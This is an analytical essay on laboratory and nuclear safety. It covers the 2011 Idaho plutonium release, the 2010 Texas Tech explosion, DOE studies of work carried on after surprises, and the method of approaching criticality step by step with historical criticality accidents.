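The Zero Power Physics Reactor was a low-power reactor that scientists used from 1969 to 1992 to test reactor core designs. By 2011 the reactor was gone, but its fuel was still in a vault next door. Much of the fuel was rectangular plates, each a piece of plutonium alloy welded into a stainless steel jacket and stored in a metal container called a clamshell. Another national laboratory wanted 33 plates for fuel research, so workers had to take them out of their clamshells and pack them for shipping.

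No plutonium can get out while the jacket is sound, so the safety of the job depended on the condition of jackets that were several decades old. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plutonium Contamination in the Zero Power Physics Reactor Facility* (2012), the accident investigation board's report, describes what the contractor, Battelle Energy Alliance, had assumed about them.

The contractor's safety analysis rated a corroded or failed plate as "extremely unlikely", with a probability below 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year, and gave no clear basis for the figure. If the figure applies to the whole vault, it means an average of less than one failure in 50,000 years. The investigators found six records of defective, swollen, dented or contaminated plates between 1972 and 1991.

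The analysts had also rated the consequences as "negligible". They had calculated the dose to someone 200 metres away, after the air had diluted the plutonium, although the people packing the plates would be at arm's length. The investigators estimated that removing the dilution would raise the dose at least a thousandfold. The contractor's dilution factor, 0.0028, gives a smaller but still large increase of about 360 times.

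The people who planned the packing job relied on these ratings. Because failed plates were rated "extremely unlikely", the radiological engineers expected no loose plutonium. They let the crew work in lab coats and gloves at an open-fronted hood instead of a sealed glovebox. The air monitor was about 15 feet from the hood and sampled air coming out of the vault, so it was badly placed to detect a leak in the hood. A portable monitor was in the room, but nobody had set it up.

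The radiation permit required the crew to consult radiation specialists if a wipe sample inside the hood showed more than 2,000 disintegrations per minute of alpha radiation, a hundred times the expected level. But no reading inside the hood, however high, automatically cancelled the permit, because the only limit that did so applied to the cart that carried the clamshells.

### Who had warned about the plates

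The reactor's former operators had kept a Suspect Fuel Log of damaged plates and labelled the containers. They also had a procedure for handling damaged plates. That procedure lapsed, and a new contractor took over the site in 2005. On the day of the accident, the log was still in the building, but neither the workers nor their managers knew what was in it.

The chairman of the site's independent safety review committee had handled these plates himself. In January 2009 he gave managers a paper that warned that the chance of finding failed plates was "greater than facility and senior management realize[s]" and recommended procedures for that case. He raised the issue again with a new director in June 2011. The contractor did not put the warning through the formal process for a possibly inadequate safety analysis, which could have led to interim controls. The DOE's Idaho office told the investigators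 it had not known about the paper.

The warning had some effect, but too late. On 27 September 2011 the contractor sent the DOE a new draft safety analysis that changed the likelihood of a breached plate to "anticipated". The contractor's staff said the chairman's information was one of the main reasons. Six weeks later the DOE was still reviewing the draft, and the crew went to work under the old analysis.

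### Twenty-five minutes on 8 November

The crew started the day with an hour-long briefing that included several "what if" situations. The investigators used video from the room to reconstruct what happened next.

| Time | What the crew found | What the plan assumed | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:40 | Warning labels on two of the four clamshells | Sound plates | Paused while the supervisor phoned the facility manager, who approved going ahead |
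| 11:01 | A plate wrapped in plastic and tape | A plate ready to pack | Took a wipe sample, found no contamination, and fetched a cutting tool |
| 11:04 | Black powder falling out of the cut wrapping | No loose plutonium | Crowded round the hood and took another sample |
| 11:05 | A sample that sent the meter off its scale | Slight contamination at most | Stopped the job at 11:06 but stayed in the room |
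| 11:07 | An alarm from the air monitor | | Began to leave |

One label, from 1982, read "Open in hood", with a note that the plate was swollen at one corner. The crew already planned to open the plate in a hood, so they may have thought their plan covered the warning, but the important information was the swelling.

The supervisor phoned the manager at 10:49, and by 10:51 he was telling the crew to go ahead. A radiation technician asked for confirmation that the manager had agreed. The manager was not in the room and had never taken the site's plutonium awareness training, which his qualification did not require.

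The wipe samples were taken from outside the wrapping, so they mostly tested whether it was intact. The clean results seemed to support the decision, but inside the wrapping, air and moisture had been getting through the plate's damaged jacket for about thirty years and had turned some of the metal into a fine powder that spreads easily.

One operator remembered asking, about two minutes before the cut, what to do if there was a fire or they found a powder. He remembered the supervisor answering that this was "not a valid question". The supervisor did not recall the conversation.

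The written procedure included no step for cutting the wrapping. It did require the crew to work "as directed by the Shift Supervisor", and the supervisor told them to cut it. The investigators concluded that this phrase had given him implied authority to add steps that nobody had analysed.

When the powder appeared, the crew took another sample and quickly closed the clamshell. Closing it quickly probably released more powder. Investigators tested a similar clamshell and found that shutting the lid fast forces air out, and that air would have carried powder with it. When staff measured the sample a month later, they found 5.5 million disintegrations per minute, 2,750 times the level that called for a consultation.

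The release contaminated 16 people. Six of them went to the site's medical centre for a treatment that helps the body excrete plutonium, and four accepted it. The first estimates of how much each person had taken in ranged from almost nothing to about five times the annual limit. Early estimates for plutonium are deliberately high, and later measurements often reduce them greatly.

### What the board concluded

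The investigators called the accident preventable. Its direct cause was the cutting and handling of the wrapping. They blamed the contractor for not analysing the plutonium hazard accurately, and both the contractor and the DOE for letting the facility operate with a safety analysis they knew was deficient. They credited the crew with pausing when they saw the labels. The system failed after that because no rule required the supervisor or the manager to consult anyone else before restarting, which left the decision to very few people.

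Similar problems had occurred earlier at the same complex. In September 2010, workers there did not do what a hold point in their radiation permit required. In October 2011, a month before the plutonium release, workers at another facility in the complex kept working after a meter went off its scale. The DOE had already withheld $250,000 of the contractor's fee that year because of poor control of radiological work.

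Among other changes, the U.S. Department of Energy board wanted the contractor to justify any handling of plutonium fuel outside a glovebox and to reinforce the rule that work stops if a procedure cannot be followed as written. Reinforcing that rule may be less useful than it sounds. The contractor's own observers had noted that operators heard so much about following procedures that they worried more about the procedure than about what was happening in the facility. The procedure used on 8 November also gave the supervisor room to improvise, so a crew anxious to follow it could have believed they were doing so.

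### A sign to read and a hazard to foresee

In Idaho, the hazard had been in the clamshell for decades, and somebody had written a label about it. The crew had to work out what the label meant, and their best source was historical information from the log or the committee chairman. They could also have returned the clamshell to the vault, where it had been since 1982, and spent a week asking about the label.

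No label could have identified the hazard at Y-12, because it formed after the spill and the clean-up added to it. The workers needed somebody who could predict what the spilled metal and the oil would become. Waiting was not obviously safe either, since the metal may have kept reacting while it sat in the furnace. A rule to stop and make things safe would not have been enough, because spraying the oil was probably an attempt to do that. The work of making something safe needs its own hazard analysis.

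In both accidents, the person who could have explained the danger was not in the room, and nobody was required to find that person. A rule that work could restart only after someone outside the crew who knew the material agreed might have prevented either accident. Such a rule could often delay work, because research produces small surprises all the time. A laboratory could limit it to surprises involving its most dangerous materials, though at Y-12 somebody would first have had to recognise that the residue was one of them.

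### Is the pattern common?

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Integrated Safety Management at the Activity Level* (TECH-37, 2012) is a useful test because its sample includes neither accident. It covers eight DOE accident investigations issued between October 2006 and November 2010 and 15 reviews by the Board's staff between June 2008 and November 2011. It also describes four less serious incidents as examples.

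Work clearly continued after a surprise in only one of the eight accidents. At Savannah River in 2010, technicians repackaging radioactive waste had to mark holes in cans with small flags. Managers had shown them how on one-gallon cans. The technicians thought the flags would fall out of the one-quart cans, but instead of telling the managers, they used their own methods. One employee suffered a contaminated puncture wound. An accident at Hanford comes close. A worker fell 50 feet through an open crane hatch, and the contractor had not reassessed the hazards when the scope of the work changed. In the other six, the main problem was that planners had missed a hazard or workers had skipped a precaution, with no obvious surprise beforehand.

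Two of the four incidents also fit. At Livermore in 2008, workers kept going when they had to do things the plan did not mention, and a pressure pulse damaged a glovebox. At a waste treatment project in Idaho in 2010, workers tried to move a badly decayed wooden box that nobody had planned for, and the release contaminated some of them internally. That makes three clear cases and one near case out of twelve. The Board picked the four incidents to illustrate its argument, so the proportion means little.

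The staff reviews are better evidence because they looked at ordinary work. Three of the 15 describe workers at Hanford's tank farms, the Nevada National Security Site and Y-12 who improvised when they could not follow the instructions. In another three, two at Savannah River and one at Sandia, the reviewers found that staff had set the radiation limits for suspending work well above the expected conditions. In two of these, they concluded that staff did so to give the work more latitude. In one case, nobody could measure the limiting quantity until the job was over. A limit like that will rarely stop work, and the Idaho permit had a similar weakness.

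In November 2012 the DOE promised the Board improvements, including an analysis of its own. The DOE's *Analysis of Integrated Safety Management at the Activity Level* (2013) examined three years of incident reports, along with the Board's findings and the department's own assessments. It found that when instructions were unclear, workers sometimes did not stop or ask questions, and sometimes invented steps to finish the job. Some supervisors joined in the work themselves and were then less able to oversee it. This had happened in Idaho too, where the supervisor worked close to the hood without having signed the radiation permit.

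The 2013 analysis is only partly independent confirmation, because TECH-37 was one of its data sources. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board and the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) also disagreed about the remedy. The Board blamed a lack of formal requirements and pointed out that some sites had forgotten earlier guidance within a few years because the DOE had sent it out only as memos. The DOE replied that many of the deficiencies suggested that sites were not applying the existing requirements properly. The Idaho accident partly supports both views, because the crew broke existing rules, but no rule required the manager to consult an expert.

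Neither study shows how dangerous it is to carry on after a surprise, because accident and incident reports cover only failures. Suppose crews meet 1,000 surprises a year, carry on after 900 of them, and have three accidents as a result. All three reports will describe a crew that should have stopped, although carrying on did no harm 897 times out of 900. The U.S. Department of Energy acknowledged in 2013 that its data left out the great majority of jobs, which people finish safely. Idaho crews had themselves been packing plutonium in the hood since about May 2010.

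Hindsight adds to the problem because investigators know which label mattered, while the crew saw it among many other labels and notes in an old facility. Laboratories could reduce both problems by recording each pause as it happens, as the researchers did at the water company, along with whom the crew consulted and what they found. The record should include pauses that turned out to be unnecessary.

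## The 2010 Texas Tech explosion and hazard analysis in university laboratories

Unlike the crews at Y-12 and in Idaho, two graduate students at Texas Tech University in Lubbock had no written procedures when an explosive compound they had made detonated in the laboratory on 7 January 2010. The senior student, who was in his fifth year, lost three fingers, burned his hands and face, and injured an eye.

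This account comes mainly from *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, a case study published by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board in 2011. The Department of Homeland Security funded research on detecting explosives that might become a threat, and Texas Tech's share of the work included making and testing new ones. The injured student had joined the project about a year before the explosion. He had no experience or formal training with such materials, so he prepared by reading the literature on his own.

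### How the limit failed

The two professors who led the research had set a limit of 100 milligrams on how much compound a student could make. They told some of the students and assumed that the senior ones would tell newcomers. None of the students the Board interviewed knew of a strict limit. They believed they should make "very small amounts", which they took to mean 200 to 300 milligrams.

The two students' early batches ranged from 50 to 300 milligrams, up to three times the 100-milligram limit. They then wanted enough material for a full set of tests. One test involved repeatedly dropping a weight from different heights onto samples of 15 to 20 milligrams, so ten drops would have used more than the limit. The students also worried that separate batches might differ. They decided to make about 10 grams at once, a hundred times the limit.

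Wanting a single uniform batch is a valid scientific reason for making a larger batch, but 10 grams would have been enough for 500 drops. Nobody knows exactly how much they made because nobody weighed it.

The students did not consult the professors before making a larger batch, and no rule in the laboratory, the department or the university required them to. Students could increase a batch by any amount they considered small. The research group met every week but mostly discussed results, so a plan to scale up could easily go unmentioned.

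The students had learned that small amounts of the compound did not ignite or explode on impact when wet, and they assumed that a larger amount would behave the same way. The senior student put about half the batch in a mortar, wetted it and gently broke up the clumps, wearing goggles. He took the goggles off and walked away, then came back to stir the compound "one more time", and it detonated.

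Two incidents about three years earlier had been warnings. In one, a student's reaction began to make loud bangs. Another student suggested taking it out of its ice bath, which made the banging worse, and the first student fled. The lesson reported to the Board's investigators was that she should have stayed to inform the emergency responders. It would have been more useful to ask why she had started the reaction without a hazard analysis.

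In the other incident, a student mixed up units and made 30 grams of a known explosive. A professor found out only by asking about the amount at a group meeting, and immediately divided the material into smaller quantities. The student who was later injured saw this. The professor clearly did not accept 30 grams as normal, so the incident differs from the normalization of deviance before the Challenger accident. But the response dealt only with that batch. Nobody wrote the limit down or reported the mistake outside the research groups, and some students did not hear of either incident until after the 2010 explosion.

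### Why quantity matters

A chemist who makes a new compound may not know what will set it off, but the amount made roughly limits the damage, because explosives differ much less in the energy they release per gram than in how easily they detonate. If a compound releases about as much energy as TNT, 100 milligrams can release roughly 400 joules, while the 5 grams or so in the student's mortar could release about 21,000. The yield limit at the National Ignition Facility is based on the same reasoning, which a chemist can apply with an ordinary balance.

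After the accident, a review board of outside experts recommended that every laboratory in the programme make no more than 500 milligrams. The figure came from Navy guidelines, which state that an explosion of that amount can injure someone but not permanently. The Texas Tech professors did not want to accept even that risk, so they set their own limit at 50 milligrams. To set either limit, people only had to decide how severe an injury they would tolerate.

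Larger batches can also behave differently. A reacting material produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. For a lump of width $L$ and mass $m$,

$$\frac{\text{heat produced}}{\text{heat lost}} \propto \frac{L^3}{L^2} = L \propto m^{1/3}$$

A batch with a hundred times the mass has about 4.6 times as much volume per unit of surface area, so a reaction that stays cool in a small tube can overheat in a large flask. Heat may have had nothing to do with the Texas Tech detonation, which happened during stirring, but the risk of overheating is still a good reason not to treat an uneventful small batch as proof that a larger one is safe. A small first batch limits the harm, but what researchers learn from it applies mainly to batches of that size. Nobody at Texas Tech had checked whether wetting the compound would still protect people from larger amounts.

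A limit on mass gives little protection against a compound that is poisonous in tiny amounts. The limit also has to cover the total amount people store and handle together, since 200 permitted batches of 50 milligrams would make 10 grams.

Some universities have instead limited how much a task can change without review. Under Stony Brook University's *Hazard Reviews/Risk Assessment*, a supervisor should review and approve a task when the quantity of chemicals changes by 25 per cent or more. This rule would have called for a review of the students' increase to 10 grams. But if each increase is measured against the previous batch, someone could go from 100 milligrams to 10 grams in 22 steps of 24 per cent without a review. A fixed ceiling would prevent this, and a laboratory could sensibly use both limits.

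### What guidance was missing

The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration's laboratory safety standard focused on chemicals that damage health through exposure and relied mainly on training for explosives and other physical hazards. Texas Tech did not have to follow the standard but had modelled its safety plan on it. As a result, the university required written procedures for using carcinogens but not for making explosives.

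The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also found little guidance elsewhere. *Prudent Practices in the Laboratory*, a standard handbook, included questions to ask about hazards but did not recommend methods of analysis or explain how a researcher could tell that a job needed someone more experienced. The chemical industry had a 550-page guide to twelve methods of hazard analysis, but it was meant for industrial plants, which often make a few products under well-defined conditions.

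Texas Tech's safety staff could inspect laboratories but not close them. They frequently found general violations and reported them to the professor and the department head, but often nothing changed. Some professors thought the inspectors were "building a case" against them.

The Board asked the American Chemical Society to write guidance for research laboratories. The Society announced a first version in *American Chemical Society issues guidelines for safer research laboratories* (2013) and published the fuller guide in 2015. Kimberly Begley Jeskie of Oak Ridge National Laboratory chaired the task force that wrote it, and Dominick Casadonte of Texas Tech was a member.

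### Four ways to analyse an experiment

The American Chemical Society recommends several methods, which researchers can combine:

| Method | What researchers do | Weakness with a new reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Answer a fixed list of questions about materials, equipment and precautions | Nobody asks about a hazard that is not on the list |
| "What if" analysis | Ask what could go wrong at each step, how likely it is and how bad it would be | Somebody has to think of the right question |
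| Job hazard analysis | Divide the task into steps, and list the hazards and controls for each | It is easy to miss a step, especially if nobody has done the task |
| Control banding | Assign the laboratory or process to one of four levels, each with standard precautions | Standard precautions may not fit unusual work |

"What if" analysis suits unknown reactions best. The Society suggests it for the first-time and high-hazard tasks that control banding handles poorly. The industrial guide also recommended it for research and development, but advised against using checklists until the pilot plant stage, when people know more about the process.

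To help people avoid missing questions, the Society suggests an industry technique of combining words such as "more", "less" and "no" with each feature of the experiment. Combining "more" with "quantity", for example, raises the question of what happens if there is much more material than usual. Another obvious question is what happens if the compound detonates while somebody is stirring it. The students could have answered that without understanding the compound's chemistry, and the answer would have been very different for 10 grams than for 100 milligrams.

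Control banding is still useful for deciding how much attention an experiment needs. The DOE does not list novelty among its grading factors, but the Society's scheme puts novel hazards in the highest level, along with explosives. At that level, a supervisor must review the written procedure and another person must be present during the work. If Texas Tech had used such a scheme, a professor would have had to read the students' plan.

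Job hazard analysis is easier after a small first batch has shown what the steps involve. In the Society's worked example, a researcher neutralises a flask of acid, which gives off heat. The instructions include a temperature at which to pause and let the mixture cool. A researcher who cannot control the heat is to lower the front of the fume hood, leave the room and tell the supervisor.

None of these methods works well if the people using them don't know what they are missing. The Society advises groups new to hazard analysis to assume they have such gaps in their knowledge, start on a small scale and perhaps add extra protection. It also advises laboratories to set thresholds for scaling up explosive materials, check that everyone understands them, and make clear who may authorise exceeding them. The limit at Texas Tech met none of these conditions.

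### How far universities use them

Some universities have adopted the methods as policy. Virginia Tech's *Hazard Assessments* covers control banding, job hazard analysis and "what if" analysis. Kansas State University's *Hazard Assessment* guidance recommends job hazard analysis and describes failing to revisit an assessment after a change as a leading indicator of accidents.

Research groups do not necessarily do what a policy requires. A University of Maryland survey (2021) included an item on whether researchers documented risk assessments for all new experimental procedures and whenever hazards changed. This is the right thing to measure, but it seems that no national survey has measured it. The need for such assessments is common. In the Maryland survey, 75 per cent of respondents worked with at least one high-hazard material or operation, such as acute toxins or chemicals that ignite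 in air.

Available evidence suggests that planning is still a weak point. *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia*, an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes an American Chemical Society review of serious incidents in university laboratories. The reviewers identified three main contributors: poor planning and risk assessment of new experiments, poor communication about hazards, and limited supervision by the lead researcher. All three were present at Texas Tech. Universities also under-report incidents, so it is hard to tell whether accidents have become rarer since the Society published its guide.

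### Whether paperwork changes behaviour

Researchers often complain that hazard forms satisfy administrators without changing what anyone does at the bench, and there is some support for this. The professors at Texas Tech knew about the university's safety plan but had not read all of it. In a 2012 survey that Bechtold (2018) describes, researchers' perception of risk did not depend on safety training or on their supervisors. Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks* reports that even in Britain, where risk assessment is a legal requirement, only about two-thirds of the scientists surveyed used their organisation's approved form.

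*A new approach for explosion accident prevention in chemical research laboratories* quotes investigators of one university accident, who warned that perceived familiarity can turn caution into "complacency". It also cites a survey in which researchers were less likely to wear protective equipment when they thought their experiments were low-risk. Students in the Texas Tech laboratory likewise decided whether to wear goggles based on how risky they thought an experiment was.

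The National Academies' *Safe Science* (2014) accepts part of the objection, acknowledging that training focused on rules may encourage compliance more than safety. It recommends making hazard analysis part of the research, including in proposals and publications. *Toward Improved Safety Culture in Academic and Industrial Chemical Laboratories* (Ezenwa, Talpade and colleagues, 2022) also calls for measures that go beyond "mere compliance". Glove use offers some evidence for this approach. Bechtold reports that researchers wear gloves more regularly than other protection because gloves also keep skin oils and bacteria out of the experiment. Similarly, a student might take more care over a hazard analysis that also helped determine how much compound the tests needed.

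The Texas Tech laboratory had no paperwork for this work, so the accident does not show that paperwork is useless. A written limit might not have stopped the students, but they would have known they were exceeding it. After the accident, the laboratories in the programme that handled explosive materials voluntarily stopped work until outside experts could audit their written procedures, which took about four months at Texas Tech and up to ten elsewhere. The university also moved its safety office under the vice president for research, who controls internal research funds. By January 2013 it had a revised safety plan that covered explosive materials, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board.

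A limit is more reliable if it doesn't depend on people remembering it. The American Chemical Society quotes Trevor Kletz, a safety specialist from the petrochemical industry, who pointed out that people who know what to do, and want to do it, still sometimes forget. Because training doesn't prevent this, he recommended changing the work to remove the opportunity for error. At Texas Tech, a professor could have kept the starting materials locked up and handed out only enough for one 100-milligram batch, so that the students would have had to ask for more before making 10 grams.

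## Approaching a nuclear chain reaction step by step

The professors at Texas Tech could choose a batch limit without knowing how their compound would behave, but physicists loading a new research reactor are trying to find the limit itself. This limit is the amount of fuel at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. They can calculate it beforehand, but the calculation may be a little wrong, and adding fuel without checking would be unsafe. They therefore add fuel in steps and measure at each step how close they are to the limit. They call this a critical experiment.

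Students at the Technical University of Dresden do a version of it on a training reactor. According to the university's manual for the exercise, *Critical Experiment* (2015), operators need a critical experiment before they first start a reactor. They need another after changing the core if they know the critical amount of fuel only from calculation. They do the experiment to check that the core holds enough fuel to run, but not too much for the control rods to control.

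### Counting neutrons

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons. Some of them split other nuclei, and the rest escape or get absorbed. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. If *k* is below 1, every chain dies out and the reactor is subcritical. At exactly 1 the reaction sustains itself, and the reactor is critical.

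Operators want a reactor to reach criticality, so the danger lies in going too far past it. Fewer than 1% of the neutrons from fission come out late, some many seconds after the nucleus splits. Just above critical, the reaction still depends on these late neutrons, and the power rises slowly enough for people and machines to control it. If somebody adds enough fuel for the reaction to grow without them, the power can multiply many times over in a fraction of a second. Physicists use the term "one dollar" for the margin between critical and the point where the reaction can sustain itself without late neutrons.

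A subcritical reactor has almost no neutrons of its own, so the staff put a small neutron source inside it. Each neutron from the source starts a chain that eventually dies out. Counting the original neutron, the average chain contains

$$M = 1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

neutrons. M is the neutron multiplication. It is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. At criticality M is infinite, which makes it a poor thing to plot, because no point on the graph marks the place to stop. Physicists plot the inverse instead. Since 1/M equals 1 − *k*, it falls towards zero and reaches it exactly at criticality.

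Staff rarely know the strength of their source, so they cannot calculate M directly. DOE's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)*, a training handbook, gives the usual substitute, which is to divide a reference count rate by the current one:

$$\frac{1}{M} = \frac{CR_0}{CR}$$

If the count doubles, 1/M halves. Nobody has to know how many neutrons the detector misses, provided that it keeps missing the same share.

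### A worked example

Suppose a university is loading a small teaching reactor. With only the source in the tank, the detector counts 100 neutrons a second. With 20 fuel rods it counts 125, so 1/M is 0.8. With 40 rods it counts 200, so 1/M is 0.5.

The second batch of 20 rods lowered 1/M by 0.3, or 0.015 per rod. If the line stays straight, it reaches zero at

$$40 + \frac{0.5}{0.015} \approx 73 \text{ rods}$$

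A common rule is to add at most half the remaining rods at a time. With 33 remaining, the staff add 16, bringing the total to 56, and measure again before deciding what to do next. The measurement works like a hold point, except that its result also determines the size of the next step.

On the straight line, 1/M should be 0.26 at 56 rods, and the detector should count about 385. Suppose it counts 556 instead. Then 1/M is 0.18, and it has been falling by 0.02 per rod. The new line reaches zero at 65 rods, so the original estimate of 73 was eight rods too high, and loading that many would have gone well past criticality. The rule now allows four more rods, but the staff should first find out why the count was so far from the prediction.

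The rule leaves room for a large error. The step from 40 rods to 56 would have reached criticality only if the true critical number were 56 or lower, rather than the 73 extrapolated from the line. The steps also shrink as the reactor gets closer to criticality, when a mistake would matter most. Operators who followed the rule strictly would never quite reach criticality, so they finish with a finer adjustment, such as moving a control rod.

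### A real loading

Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico teaches the method to safety engineers on a real assembly. Harms (2011), in *Critical Experiment Training at Sandia*, gives the figures from a class that August. The staff started with 836 rods, for which they had calculated a *k* of about 0.95. These are the results from one of the two detectors:

| Rods loaded | Count rate | Projected critical number | Half-distance limit for the next loading |
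|---|---|---|---|
| 836 | 6,130 | | |
| 895 | 9,237 | 1,011 | 953 |
| 950 | 15,377 | 1,033 | 991 |
| 989 | 24,647 | 1,054 | 1,021 |
| 1,022 | 48,744 | 1,056 | 1,039 |
| 1,039 | 98,406 | 1,056 | 1,047 |
| 1,047 | 165,607 | 1,059 | 1,053 |
| 1,055 | 626,813 | 1,058 | 1,056 |

The true critical number of rods was about 1,060. The first projection was 48 rods too low, which is a safe error, and the error shrank as the class got closer. The loading went slightly over the half-distance limit twice, the second time probably because the smallest step in this experiment was eight rods.

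The order of work matters as much as the calculations. Staff place the fuel rods in a tank without water. Water slows neutrons, which makes them much more likely to split uranium, so the dry assembly is far from critical while people are beside it. The staff then raise the safety rods, which absorb neutrons, so that they are ready to drop. They clear the room before they fill the tank, raise the control rod and count neutrons, so nobody is near the assembly when it is most dangerous. Before anyone goes back in, they drain the tank, lower the control rod and drop the safety rods.

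### The rules around the plot

The American standard for this work, ANSI/ANS-1, is voluntary. It dates from 1967 and was last renewed in 2024. The foreword to the American Nuclear Society's *Conduct of Critical Experiments* (2000) acknowledges that staff often cannot fix the exact settings for controls or shutdown devices beforehand, because the experiment provides that information. It also accepts a higher chance of an accident than anyone would tolerate in a power reactor, because these assemblies hold few radioactive fission products and staff run them remotely, behind shielding.

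The planning rules resemble those at the national laboratories. Managers and the regulator approve written limits for each facility, and each new programme of experiments gets an independent review. A single line of management is responsible for safety, and operators must be trained for their work.

The rules on automatic shutdown are stricter. Every assembly needs at least two safety devices that work automatically at a preset radiation level and that staff can also trigger by hand. In May 2026 the American Nuclear Society confirmed in *ANS Issues a Response to an Inquiry on ANS-1-2000 (R2024)* (2026) that each device must be able to take the assembly at least one dollar below critical, so one is enough if the other fails. The devices must also remove reactivity, the measure of how far an assembly is from critical, faster than any anticipated operation can add it. At least two detectors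 must each be able to trigger a shutdown independently, and a loss of power to any safety device must also trigger one.

Instruments are useful only if they are working and switched on. At Dresden, students check that the control rods drop properly before they begin, and may not start unless the shutdown systems work.

A second person can catch an experimenter's mistakes. In 1953 an operator at Sarov, a Russian weapons laboratory, was working alone against the rules when he fitted 5-millimetre spacers instead of the 10-millimetre ones in the plan. The assembly went past critical and part of its core melted. At Los Alamos in 1952, however, two people independently made the same error in a calculation, and the assembly they approved released a burst of radiation. The rules required a plot of 1/M, but nobody had drawn one. McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues (2000) point out in *A Review of Criticality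 Accidents 2000 Revision* that it would have shown clearly that the last step was unsafe. Nobody received any radiation because the controls were remote.

The plot also makes it easier to know when to stop. In an ordinary laboratory, somebody has to judge whether conditions have changed enough to matter. Here the staff can compare a predicted count with a measured one, and if the two disagree, they should add nothing more until they can explain the difference. At Dresden, the operators must shut down at once and remove some fuel if the readings show that the core holds too much.

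### Two deaths at Los Alamos

On 21 August 1945 an experimenter at Los Alamos was stacking heavy metal bricks by hand around a plutonium core to reflect escaping neutrons back into it. As he held the last brick over the stack, he noticed from the neutron counters that adding it would take the assembly past critical. He drew his hand back, but the brick slipped and fell onto the stack. He knocked it off, but he died 28 days later.

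On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin was demonstrating the technique to several people with the same core. He was lowering a metal shell over it, with one edge resting on the tip of a screwdriver, when the shell slipped into place. Slotin died nine days later, and the other seven people in the room received radiation doses.

In 1945 the counters worked and the experimenter read them correctly. But a single slip could still cause an accident, and the assembly could be shut down only by taking it apart by hand.

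People did these experiments by hand because of wartime urgency, according to Hugh Paxton's history in the course notes *Nuclear Criticality Safety* (Schlesser, 1992). After Slotin's accident, operators at Los Alamos ran them from a quarter of a mile away, and Oak Ridge and later Hanford used shielded cells.

McLaughlin and colleagues describe 60 accidents in which a chain reaction got out of control, not counting those in large power reactors. Of these, 22 happened in plants that process nuclear material, where nobody intended a chain reaction. The other 38 happened in reactors and critical experiments, 5 in working reactors and 33 in facilities where people were studying the assembly itself. Like the DOE's accident reports, the review leaves out work that went well.

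Eight of the 38 accidents were fatal, killing 12 people in total. Everyone who died was beside the assembly or on top of the reactor. Remote operation did not prevent accidents, but on this record it was very good at preventing deaths. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020) dates the last reported accident anywhere to 1999.

### Four conditions

A stepwise approach is safe here because four things are true:

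1. There is an early signal that people can measure. The neutron count rises long before the assembly becomes critical.
2. A theory connects the signal to the danger point. 1/M is zero at criticality, so the staff know where on the graph the danger lies.
3. Each step is small enough to reverse.
4. The assembly can shut down faster than the danger can grow.

The Texas Tech students had none of these. Their tests on small wet samples did not tell them how close a larger sample was to exploding. The theory behind 1/M also gives a reason to expect the line on the graph to continue. Forecasts of what an AI model will be able to do are weaker because they extend trends without such a theory.

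### Where the plot misleads

A real plot of 1/M is seldom straight. TU Dresden's manual labels two kinds of curve "safe" and "dangerous". A safe curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, so the early projections are too low, as they were at Sandia. A dangerous curve stays high and then drops sharply, as in the worked example, so the early projections are too high. The shape depends mostly on where the staff put the source and the detector. A detector in the wrong place can miss most of the increase in multiplication until late in the approach. The Dresden students therefore use two detectors and go by the earlier of the two projected critical points.

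Staff can also read the count too soon. After each step the count takes time to settle, and it takes longer the closer the assembly is to critical. By the manual's formula, it takes ten times as long at a *k* of 0.99 as at 0.9. An early reading is too low, which makes 1/M too high and puts the projected critical point too far away. At Hanford in 1951, operators withdrew a safety rod from a tank of plutonium solution in steps, without waiting long enough between them. The tank went past critical when it was 93 per cent full.

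A detector can also stop responding as power rises. At Vinca, in Yugoslavia, in 1958, staff were raising the water in a reactor in steps to bring it close to critical. After the last step, two detectors reached the highest value they could show and levelled off while the power kept rising. Detectors also level off in a subcritical reactor, so the readings looked normal. A third detector behaved erratically, so the staff disconnected it. After several minutes, one of the experimenters smelled ozone and realised what had happened. Of the six people there, one died and five had severe radiation sickness.

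Every point on the graph also applies only to the arrangement the staff measured. At Livermore in 1963, staff took seven good measurements while raising the middle of a uranium assembly into a ring of metal and reflector. The eighth step looked normal, and then the uranium melted and caught fire. Investigators thought the middle part had been slightly off centre and had lifted some of the rings, which then dropped into place. The seven readings had been accurate, but for an assembly with its rings out of position. Shielding kept the highest dose to 0.12 rem.

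More often people changed something themselves and assumed it wouldn't matter. In April 1968 two specialists at Chelyabinsk-70, another Russian weapons laboratory, who had theatre tickets for that evening, repeated an experiment from earlier that day with a plastic ball added in the middle. The senior man expected the ball to have little effect, although their own rules included the principle that "Every unmeasured system is assumed to be critical". They had not moved the lower half of the assembly back to its safe starting position, and the instrument that should have warned them was off. Both died.

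At the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, in February 1971, a supervisor judged that two reflector materials were nearly equivalent and had calculations for only one. He began pumping water into the core without the rest of his crew and without a neutron source in place, so there were almost no neutrons to count as the core approached criticality. When it went critical, he and a visiting scientist each received about 1,500 rem to the feet.

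Reversing a step is not always safe either. In Sandia's class, students watch the count as the staff move two halves of a core together, one row of rods at a time. The count rises about nineteenfold until the halves are three rows apart, then falls because the fuel displaces the water between them. Pulling the halves apart again would first raise the count twelvefold. At Los Alamos in 1951, a shutdown caused an accident when a device pulled one piece of uranium out of a water tank and the rush of water swung it closer to another piece.

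In May 1971 another team at the Kurchatov Institute did the approach itself properly. They added rods a few at a time, plotted 1/M after each step and found that 1,790 tightly packed rods were critical. They then inserted the control rods, and four people went in to look at the assembly while it was still full of water. After earlier experiments the staff had drained the tank through a slow valve, which took 15 to 20 minutes, but this time the supervisor ordered them to use the fast one. The rush of water bent the plate under the rods, and the rods fell out of their holder and fanned out.

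When the rods spread further apart, there was more water between them, and in that arrangement about 260 rods would have been enough for a chain reaction. Two of the four people died. Nobody had calculated whether the plate was strong enough, although the team's measurements showed how dangerous spreading the rods would be.

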